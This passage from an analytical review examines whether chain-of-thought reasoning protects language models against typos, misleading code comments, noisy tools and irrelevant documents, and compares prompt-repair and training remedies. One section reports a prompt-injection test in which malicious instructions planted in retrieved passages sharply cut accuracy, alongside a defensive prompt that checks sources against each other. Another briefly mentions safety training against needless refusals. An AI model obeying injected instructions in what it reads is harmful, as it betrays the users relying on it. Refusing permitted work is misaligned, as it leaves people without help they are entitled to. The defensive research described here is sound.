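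These percentages are shares of clean accuracy, which averaged about 57% for direct answers and 78% with chain-of-thought prompting. The same loss in percentage points is therefore a smaller share of clean accuracy with reasoning. The table gives both measures for each kind of change, based on results from an earlier version of *CodeCrash*.

| Change to the program | Direct, share lost | With reasoning, share lost | Direct, points lost | With reasoning, points lost |
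|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disorganized code | 24.6% | 14.6% | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| False comments | 24.1% | 14.9% | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| False print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| False hints about the result | 19.7% | 6.2% | 11.1 | 4.6 |

The disorganized programs have meaningless variable names, needlessly complicated conditions and added code that never runs. Lam and colleagues give them half the weight in the overall average. With that weighting, accuracy drops by 13.1 points for direct answers and about 10 with reasoning, so reasoning reduces the drop by about 3 points.

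Reasoning helped most against false hints. A model that works through the program line by line gets its own result, which it can use instead of the hint. But with false print statements, accuracy fell by slightly more points when the models reasoned than when they did not. Lam and colleagues observed that models often copied the printed messages into their reasoning and then misread the program because of them. A print statement is a line of code, so a model that follows the program step by step has to process it.

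The averages also hide large differences between models. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's overall drop shrank from 12.4 to 3.9 points, while Qwen2.5-14B's grew from 14.7 to 19.3. Lam and colleagues name two ways reasoning still fails. Models get distracted by the misleading text, or they rationalize it by arguing that it must be true.

### More effort can help or harm the same model

The study also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, at low and high effort. The table shows the points it lost on the 479 questions about human-written programs.

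| Change to the program | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Disorganized code | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| False comments | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| False print statements | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| False hints about the result | 19.6 | 28.4 |

More reasoning effort reduced the accuracy drop for three kinds of change and increased it for false hints. The pattern was the same on the 800 questions about machine-written programs. The increase for false hints is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a token limit may have contributed. With false hints, the longest high-effort trace reached the limit of 20,000 tokens, while no trace in the other high-effort conditions in the table exceeded 9,000. If the model ran out of tokens while still checking its answer, the scorer would have counted that as a mistake.

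False hints barely reduced the accuracy of two other reasoning models. On the same programs, DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.6 points and QwQ-32B lost 1.0, but their traces became two to three times as long. In 4 of the 479 cases, QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens, and one of these traces ended with more than 12,000 repetitions of "Hmm". In an example from Lam, QwQ-32B computed the correct result, −1, and then noticed a comment that gave the result as 12. It tried to prove that 12 was right and could not resolve the contradiction.

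### Typos with reasoning switched off and on

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with its reasoning effort set to "none" and to "high". They introduced typos into 10% of the words. The table shows the points of accuracy lost, so a negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Benchmark | Keyboard noise, reasoning off | Keyboard noise, reasoning on | Swapped characters, reasoning off | Swapped characters, reasoning on |
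|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

Under keyboard noise, accuracy fell by 0.093 with reasoning off and by 0.147 with it on, although accuracy on clean inputs was almost the same (0.908 and 0.905). Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the drop worse. They suggest that an early misreading affects more steps in a long trace, but they did not test this explanation.

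The sample is too small to establish that reasoning did harm. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points. The comparison combines sixteen such accuracies: four benchmarks, clean and misspelt, with reasoning off and on. If they are independent, the standard error of the 5.5-point difference is about 3.5 points. The 95% interval is then about −1 to +12, so reasoning could have helped slightly or done a lot of harm.

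Most of the difference also comes from one benchmark, HellaSwag. Without it, the gap under keyboard noise shrinks from 5.5 points to 1.7. On PIQA, reasoning reduced the accuracy drop for both kinds of typo. On GSM8K, some typos may again have changed the numbers in the problems.

GPT-4o's results don't show a general pattern of harm from reasoning either. Under keyboard noise, its average drop over the four benchmarks was 5.25 points both for direct answers and with chain-of-thought prompting. Swapped characters lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 42% to 40% without reasoning and from 90% to 70% with it. Asking GPT-4o to reason is therefore still better for arithmetic, even though its accuracy drops more when it does.

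For GPT-5.4, turning reasoning off may be the better choice under keyboard noise. Its average accuracy was 81.5% with reasoning off and 75.8% with it on, and the interval for this gap runs from about 0 to 11 points.

### Why maths suffers more from typos

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that typos reduced performance more on reasoning tasks than on simpler ones. They tested 18 open-weight models in up to 12 languages, with typos that imitate how people mistype on each language's keyboard. The typos didn't change digits or number words, so altered quantities can't explain the results.

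Typos in 70% of the words lowered the Qwen models' average accuracy on MGSM, a multilingual set of maths word problems, from about 40% to 27%. Accuracy was more robust on XNLI, where a model judges how two sentences relate in meaning, and typos in 10% of the words barely affected the Qwen models there. Accuracy also fell on the harder AIME problems.

This comparison is between tasks, so it doesn't show what would have happened on MGSM without reasoning. A long calculation may be fragile because every step has to be right, but answering directly could be at least as fragile.

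The gap between the tasks also depends on how one measures it. In a four-language test, raising the share of misspelt words from 10% to 70% lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 12.6 points on XNLI and 15.0 on MGSM. Each XNLI question has three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33%. Gemma's accuracy there fell from 55.8% to 43.2%, losing more than half of its margin over guessing.

Accuracy also depends on how realistic the typos are. With typos in 70% of the words, the same model solved 38.8% of the MGSM problems when the typos followed keyboard layouts and 12.0% when they did not. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because they have seen similar ones in training. A test with random character changes may therefore overestimate how much users' typos reduce accuracy.

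### Irrelevant documents and faulty tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps, often by using other programs, known as tools. Its prompt fills with tool results and conversation, which may be wrong or irrelevant. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models under these conditions. Another language model altered the user's messages or the tools' results. Its instructions were tuned to make a strong agent fail while keeping the task solvable, so the noise was harsher than ordinary accidental errors.

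Wang and colleagues report that thinking models, their term for models that reason before acting, were less robust than the others in most scenarios. They explain that these models often treat noise as an important signal and then fabricate reasons to make it fit. They attribute this to training data from which developers have removed most of the noise.

The published scores don't clearly support the claim that thinking itself lowers robustness. The thinking and non-thinking groups contain different sets of models, so comparing them mixes the effect of thinking with other differences. Eight models appear in both groups, and the table shows their average losses in percentage points. The search tasks are questions that require facts from several documents, while τ²-bench and VitaBench involve conversations with a user.

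| Tasks | Source of noise | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Tools | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| τ²-bench | User | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| VitaBench | Tools | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| VitaBench | User | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| Search | Tools | 7.1 | 8.4 |

For these eight models, thinking made almost no difference to the drop. On τ²-bench, it raised the success rate by about 7.5 points with both clean and noisy tools, and six of the eight models lost a smaller share of their success to tool noise when thinking was on. Rationalizing may well explain individual failures, but the paired results give no evidence that it makes thinking models more fragile overall.

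Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models with irrelevant text added to the input. The text was a random document, an unrelated chat or a distractor written to resemble the question. A random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on GPQA from 84.4% to 72.0%. The largest reported loss was 80.6%, for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. That figure is based on the harmonic mean of eleven scores, which gives very low scores a lot of weight, and one score had fallen from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the loss is about 45%.

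The models produced longer traces and became less accurate as distractors more closely resembled the question. Lee and colleagues conclude that more reasoning leads to worse performance in noisy settings. But they didn't set the amount of reasoning, so the confusing text may have caused both the long traces and the wrong answers. They also didn't test the models with reasoning switched off. The experiments with o3-mini and GPT-5.4 are more informative because each changed the effort setting of a single model.

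None of these comparisons covers a model released since mid-2026. The o3-mini results come from a much older model, so they show what can happen at high effort but not how current models behave.

### Four conditions for protection

These results make it possible to test four plausible conditions under which reasoning might make the drop smaller.

| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| The information needed for the answer survives | Supported as necessary, but not sufficient |
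| The model can notice that something is wrong | Conjecture |
| The task benefits from working in steps | Supported for higher accuracy, not for a smaller drop |
| The trace checks the noise against something reliable | Supported for code, conjecture for typos |

Reasoning can't restore information that is missing and has no substitute. In *AgentNoiseBench*, tools that failed to run hurt performance more than tools that returned incomplete or redundant results. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent losing its only evidence about its surroundings. But accuracy can also fall when no necessary information is missing, as it did in *CodeCrash*, where every program still contained everything a model needed.

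Reasoning may be more reliable when the model notices the problem, but this is a guess, because nobody has yet compared matched cases in which a model does and doesn't notice the same typo. Models usually recovered when von Recum and colleagues put an obviously foreign paragraph into their reasoning, and distractors that resembled the question did more harm than random text in most of the models Lee and colleagues tested. In QwQ-32B, however, noticing the contradiction between −1 and 12 started the loop.

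Reasoning can raise a model's accuracy without protecting it against perturbations. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on clean GSM8K problems by 48 points, but swapped characters lowered its accuracy more with reasoning than without. The agents on τ²-bench succeeded more often with thinking on, but noise lowered their success rate by just as many points as with it off.

The fourth condition fits the results for code best. A program determines its own output, so a reasoning trace that works through the program can contradict a false hint. An experiment by Lam and colleagues with false comments in code supports this explanation. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to ignore comments raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1% with chain-of-thought prompting, but only from 39.7% to 41.8% when it answered directly.

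A model may be unable to correct a typo by rereading the prompt, because it will see the same damaged word again. If the word is spelt correctly elsewhere in the question, or the surrounding words make it clear, the model could use that in its reasoning to correct its reading. We still don't know whether models do this often enough to reduce the drop in accuracy.

### A decision procedure

1. **Set aside inputs that have lost necessary information.** Ask the user again or repeat the tool call.
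2. **Test each kind of noise separately.** Run the model on clean and noisy versions of the same questions, with reasoning off and on. Use the effort setting and token limit planned for real use, and count unfinished answers as wrong.
3. **Choose the setting by expected accuracy.** Weight the clean and noisy results by how often each kind of input occurs, and allow for the cost of longer output.
4. **Judge protection separately.** Compare the two drops, and check that they differ by more than chance would explain.
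5. **Read some of the failed traces.** If they treat the noise as evidence, test a higher effort setting before adopting it, since it may make the problem worse.

When there is no time for a test, reasoning is safest to rely on if the model can work out the answer from an intact source, such as the code in a program with misleading comments. For typos, accuracy on clean inputs is the better guide, so reasoning makes sense for tasks the model can't do well without it. Agents may succeed more often with reasoning, but there is no basis for expecting them to tolerate noise better.

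Suppose an insurer wants GPT-5.4 to answer customers' yes-or-no questions about their policies, and a fifth of the messages contain many typos. The insurer sends messages with a garbled date or amount back to the customer. For the rest, the closest published results are for BoolQ with keyboard noise.

| | Clean messages | Messages with typos | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 88% | 77% | 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 77 = 85.8% |
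| Reasoning on | 89% | 70% | 0.8 × 89 + 0.2 × 70 = 85.2% |

The two settings are nearly equal, so the insurer starts with reasoning off, which is cheaper. On these figures, reasoning gains 1 point on clean messages and loses 7 on messages with so many typos, so it would give higher accuracy only if fewer than one message in eight were of the second kind.

That 7-point loss is uncertain, with an interval from a 5-point gain to a 19-point loss. The insurer's case may also be easier than the benchmark, because its policy documents contain no typos and the model can compare a misspelt question with clean text as it reasons. The insurer therefore collects about 600 real messages with typos and runs each one with reasoning off and on, which gives it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points. If reasoning improves accuracy by enough to justify its cost, the insurer switches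 it on. Otherwise it leaves reasoning off and repeats the test when it changes models.

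## Protecting the reasoning from a corrupted input

If reasoning doesn't protect a model well enough, a developer can repair the prompt before the model reads it, give the model a more careful way to reason, or train the model differently. Repairing the prompt is the most direct remedy because a perfect repair would restore the clean prompt, but repairs often introduce new errors.

### Repairing the prompt

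Zhu and colleagues compared four remedies on Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 questions per condition and typos in 10% of the words. The first was a spellchecker, and the second was a warning that the prompt might contain noise. In the third, self-repair, the model rewrote the prompt before answering it. In the fourth, the larger Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the prompt instead. The table shows how many accuracy points each remedy added, with the share of the accuracy drop it recovered in brackets.

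| Remedy | BoolQ, keyboard noise | BoolQ, swapped characters | GSM8K, keyboard noise | GSM8K, swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spellchecker | +3 (30%) | −1 (−10%) | +2 (13%) | −4 (−29%) |
| Warning about noise | −15 (−150%) | −8 (−80%) | −4 (−25%) | −7 (−50%) |
| Self-repair | −60 (−600%) | −62 (−620%) | +8 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| Rewriting by the 70B model | +8 (114%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

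No remedy helped in more than two of the four conditions. Many of the changes amount to a few questions in 100 and could be due to chance, but the losses from self-repair on BoolQ are far too large to be. Under keyboard noise, self-repair cut BoolQ accuracy from 73% to 13%.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the 13% score on BoolQ to self-repair rewriting parts of the passages that the answers depended on, but this is probably not the whole explanation. Guessing gives about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so a model with a useless passage should still score far above 13%. Perhaps many rewritten prompts lost the question or the instruction to answer yes or no, so the model's responses didn't contain an answer that could be scored.

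A wrong correction can do more harm than the typo it replaces. For example, a typo in a problem about a juggler who lost ten balls might turn "ten" into "tne". A model may work out the intended word, or at least treat "tne" as an error. A program that picks the most common word within two letter changes will choose "the". The result, "He lost the balls", reads normally, so nothing shows that a number is missing.

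The results for the 70B model are harder to explain. As a rewriter, it recovered none of the drop of about 20 points on GSM8K under either kind of typo. Yet when Llama-3.3-70B answered GSM8K problems itself, keyboard noise lowered its accuracy by only 5 points, so it could apparently read most of the misspelt words. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a more capable rewriter doesn't solve the problem. Before accepting that, one would want to check a sample of the rewritten prompts to see whether the typos were still there or the rewriting had damaged something else.

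Zhu and colleagues found that attention and token content must be restored together, and they attribute these failures to each remedy repairing only one of the two. This explanation fits the warning but not the rewriting. Changing "hlaf" to "half" before the model reads the prompt restores both, as their test with the clean tokens showed. When a rewrite fails, it more likely missed the typo, chose the wrong word or changed something that was correct.

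### Detecting typos without repairing them

Zhu and colleagues also built a defence that works on individual words and needs only the misspelt prompt. It flags words that are rare, that a small language model gives a low probability in context, or that the tokenizer splits into unusually many pieces. The best general detector took a majority vote of these signals. Its F1 score, which combines the share of typos detected with the share of flagged words that are typos, was 0.77 to 0.81.

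The repair step then replaced each flagged word with the most common dictionary word within two letter changes. This restored the original word in 67% of the misspelt cases, and a cautious version limited to one letter change restored it in 70%. The defence was tested on four models and two benchmarks, with characters swapped in 10% of the words. It produced no significant improvement in any of the eight model-benchmark combinations and a significant loss in one. It did no significant damage to clean prompts.

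So detection works much better than correction, which suggests using detection on its own. A product could ask the user to confirm a flagged word instead of guessing the intended one. This would still miss a typo that turns one number into another.

### Correcting first and answering second

*Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result with a two-stage method. In the first stage, GPT-4o receives pairs of perturbed and original questions and writes an instruction for turning the perturbed version into the original. A model then uses this instruction to correct new questions. In the second stage, GPT-4o receives corrected questions with their answers and writes another instruction to guide the model that answers.

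The main tests used GPT-3.5-turbo on six sets of arithmetic problems. Its average accuracy was 84.3% on clean questions with ordinary prompting. The table shows its average accuracy on perturbed questions.

| Perturbation | Ordinary prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or shuffled characters | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Lookalike symbols | 76.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
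| Words out of order | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Words that sound alike | 72.2% | 79.0% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant information | 58.9% | 58.4% | 74.0% |

The two-stage method has the highest average in every row, but chain-of-thought prompting is within 3 points of it except with irrelevant information. Comparing either method with 84.3% may also overstate its protection, because that figure is for ordinary prompting. If the second instruction also raises accuracy on clean questions, some of the apparent protection is a general improvement.

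To separate the effects of the two stages, Mu and colleagues tested correction alone on three of the problem sets. With wrong characters in the questions, correction alone raised accuracy on GSM8K from 69.1% to 73.8%, compared with 75.7% on clean questions. The full method scored 73.9% in that comparison but 72.9% in the main results, so the second stage added little or nothing there. It added more when the errors were similar-sounding words, including 5.5 points on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

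Asking the model to correct the question and answer it in a single reply gave lower accuracy than ordinary prompting in four of the six comparisons and higher accuracy in only one. The warning about noise in Zhu and colleagues' test may have failed for the same reason, since it also left the model to deal with typos and solve the problem at once.

### Do the two studies conflict?

In the most comparable condition, both studies recovered at least half of the lost accuracy. Self-repair recovered 8 of the 16 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost on GSM8K under keyboard noise, and correction alone recovered 4.7 of the 6.6 points that GPT-3.5-turbo lost to wrong characters. Spellchecker results were mixed in both studies. Mu and colleagues found that a dictionary-based spellchecker helped in five of six conditions but lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4% on one set of word problems with wrong characters.

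The remaining differences have several likely causes:

- **The text.** Mu and colleagues corrected short questions. A BoolQ prompt contains a whole passage, so a rewriter has more chances to change a fact.
- **The typos.** Zhu and colleagues placed typos at random, and some hit numbers. Mu and colleagues had GPT-4o write the perturbed questions, told it to keep them understandable and gave it the correct answer. Those errors should be easier to undo.
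- **Advance knowledge.** The correction instruction came from examples of the same five perturbations that the test used. Zhu and colleagues' rewriters had no such examples, as far as their description shows.

The strength of the model that writes the instructions seems to matter less. With wrong characters in the input, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 69.0% when GPT-4o wrote the instructions and 68.1% when GPT-3.5-turbo did, compared with 61.3% for ordinary prompting.

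The gains are also much smaller for better models. Mu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini on the 254 AQUA questions. Averaged over the three models, the two-stage method raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.8 points, depending on the perturbation. Without the method, wrong characters lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. With words out of order, the method scored 84.4%, above the clean score of 82.8%, so at least part of that gain can't come from protecting against the perturbation.

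### Checking sources against each other

When a prompt contains several sources and only one is corrupted, the model can rely on the others instead of repairing the corrupted one. *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought* (Wang, Hosseini and Feizi, 2025) proposes a prompt for this case that numbers the passages and tells the model to pick out the relevant ones, then the most reliable of those, meaning the ones that most of the others support. A few worked examples demonstrate these steps. In one, a passage gives 11 as the next number in a code and two others give 10. The model notes which passages are relevant, chooses the two that agree and answers 10.

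Wang and colleagues tested 18 models on 100 questions from each of two question-answering benchmarks, with ten retrieved passages per question. They corrupted the last passage by either inserting a malicious instruction or replacing its content with invented facts that supported a wrong answer. On Natural Questions, the malicious instruction reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 60% to 3% with ordinary prompting, but accuracy was 50% with the defensive examples.

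Averaged across models and benchmarks, the method raised accuracy by 25.2 points against inserted instructions and by 12.2 points against invented facts. Accuracy on unattacked inputs rose by only 1.3 points, so nearly all of the gain came from resisting the attacks. Models that already resisted them had little room to improve. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest score on Natural Questions was 60% with ordinary prompting and 59% with the defensive examples.

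The model can check the corrupted passage against the nine reliable ones, just as it can check a misleading comment against the code. A question with a typo usually comes with no intact copy, so these results are little evidence about typos. The method should also fail if an attacker corrupts most of the passages.

It isn't clear how much of the protection comes from the reasoning itself. Unlike the ordinary prompt, the defensive prompt contains an instruction to look for reliable sources and an example with an unreliable one. Keeping both but removing the written reasoning from the examples would show what the reasoning adds.

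### Running code instead of writing out steps

Another idea is to replace part of the written reasoning with a program, which doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 problems from *GSM-Symbolic*, each paired with the original problem it was based on. The model wrote out its reasoning, wrote one program that computed the answer, or wrote code one step at a time and saw each result before continuing.

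| Method | Original problems | Changed problems | Drop in points | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

Written reasoning did slightly better than code, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.096). The gap between the first two drops is 4 problems in 1,000. Many of the problems are variants of the same original, so one difficult original counts several times. Both code methods failed on 9 of the 11 variants of a problem about corn and cannoli, while written reasoning failed on 2. That problem accounts for about half of the extra wrong answers with one program and nearly all with code in steps.

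The changed problems have new names and numbers and usually a new answer, so they don't test meaning-preserving perturbations. On one problem, all three methods gave about 162 instead of 342, which Kutakh attributes to a misunderstanding that came before any reasoning. Writing a program can't correct that kind of mistake, and the same should be true when a typo causes it. For example, if a model misses the second halving because of "hlaf", its code will compute 16 / 2 = 8.

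### Training on mistakes and on sound steps

Training could teach a model to recover from errors in its own trace. AdvChain, a safety-training method from 2025, uses traces in which the model starts to drift towards a harmful answer or a needless refusal and then corrects itself. The correction matters because the models in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that were trained on scrambled traces wrote scrambled traces too. For typos, the equivalent would be a trace in which the model misreads "hlaf", notices the mistake and corrects it. AdvChain was designed for harmful requests, though, so its results can't show whether this would work.

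Zhu and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, intervening even earlier, for instance by varying how the tokenizer splits words during training so that the model doesn't depend on one familiar split.

Process supervision rewards the steps of a trace as well as the answer. In Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, the main task is choosing the best move in a chess position. The models first learn to write traces in a fixed format, so that a program can extract each claim, such as which piece a move captures or how likely it is to win. The program compares these claims with the rules of chess and the output of a chess engine. The total reward is

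reward = (correct format) + (quality of the move) + λ × (weighted average of the scores for the claims)

where λ sets how much the reasoning counts. The weights shift during training towards the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong most often.

For Qwen3-8B, this hardly changed accuracy compared with rewarding only the format and the move (53.6% against 53.4%), but the traces improved. In 97.8% of positions, up from 72.1%, the final move was the one the trace rated highest. A much smaller model showed the same pattern on GSM8K. About 76% of its answers were correct under either kind of training, while the share of correct arithmetic steps rose from 65.8% to 90.5%.

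Kim and colleagues then edited the traces to see whether the chosen move would change, and separately changed the instructions in the prompt.

| | Reward for the answer only | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Move changed after an edit to the trace's conclusion | 57.8% | 83.6% |
| Move changed after an edit to the winning chances | 41.5% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy with the original prompt | 51.8% | 54.2% |
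| Accuracy without reminders about chess | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy with free-form reasoning | 47.7% | 49.4% |

Process supervision made the answer depend much more on the trace. The edit to the conclusion may only show that the model copies the last move in the trace, but the edit to the winning chances is better evidence that the model uses its analysis.

Under the changed prompts, accuracy fell by 2.0 and 4.8 points with process supervision and by 1.4 and 4.1 points without it, although Kim and colleagues write that it also fell less with supervision. The drops differ by only 0.6 and 0.7 points, so the two models were probably about equally robust. The supervised model remained more accurate in every condition because it started higher.

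The result still shows that a model can rely much more on its trace without becoming much more sensitive to the prompt. But the changed instructions left the chess position intact, and a typo in the position itself might have a very different effect. If the model misreads the board, rewards for sound steps could even lead to more wrong answers. Suppose typos damage 10% of a model's traces and the answer follows a damaged trace 40% of the time. Then 4% of answers become wrong. If training halves the number of damaged traces but makes the answer follow them 90% of the time, 4.5% become wrong.

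For Romanou and colleagues' claim, this means that a stronger link between trace and answer makes an intact trace more useful and a damaged one more harmful. We should therefore expect process supervision to protect a model from typos only if it also makes misreadings rarer or easier to correct, and traces written about an intact question can't show whether it does.

### How to check a remedy

A remedy has to run on clean prompts too, because developers can't know in advance which prompts will be damaged. Suppose rewriting prompts adds 8 points of accuracy on those with typos and removes 2 on clean ones. If one prompt in five has typos, the gain and the loss cancel out.

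The test should include perturbations that were not used to design the remedy. For a method like that of Mu and colleagues, an evaluator can write the correction instruction using four of the five kinds of error, test it on the fifth, and repeat this with each kind held out in turn. Real user messages are even better, and they should include correct but unusual words, such as surnames, drug names and product codes, which a corrector is most likely to change by mistake.

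Accuracy alone may not show what a rewriter has changed, so the evaluator should compare the text before and after. A simple program can list every number, name and negation that differs. In deployment, the same program could reject a rewrite that alters any of them and use the original prompt instead. That would have limited the kind of damage self-repair did on BoolQ, though it would also block some good corrections.

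On AQUA, the two-stage method used 1.74 to 3.00 times as many tokens per question as ordinary prompting, or roughly 600 to 1,200 more. With wrong characters, it raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy there by 5.1 points, or one more right answer for every 20 questions, which took 12,000 to 24,000 extra tokens. For the three newer models, the gain was 1.3 points. If the overhead per question were the same, each additional right answer would take about 46,000 to 92,000 extra tokens, and the developer should check whether using them on a better model or more reasoning would achieve more.
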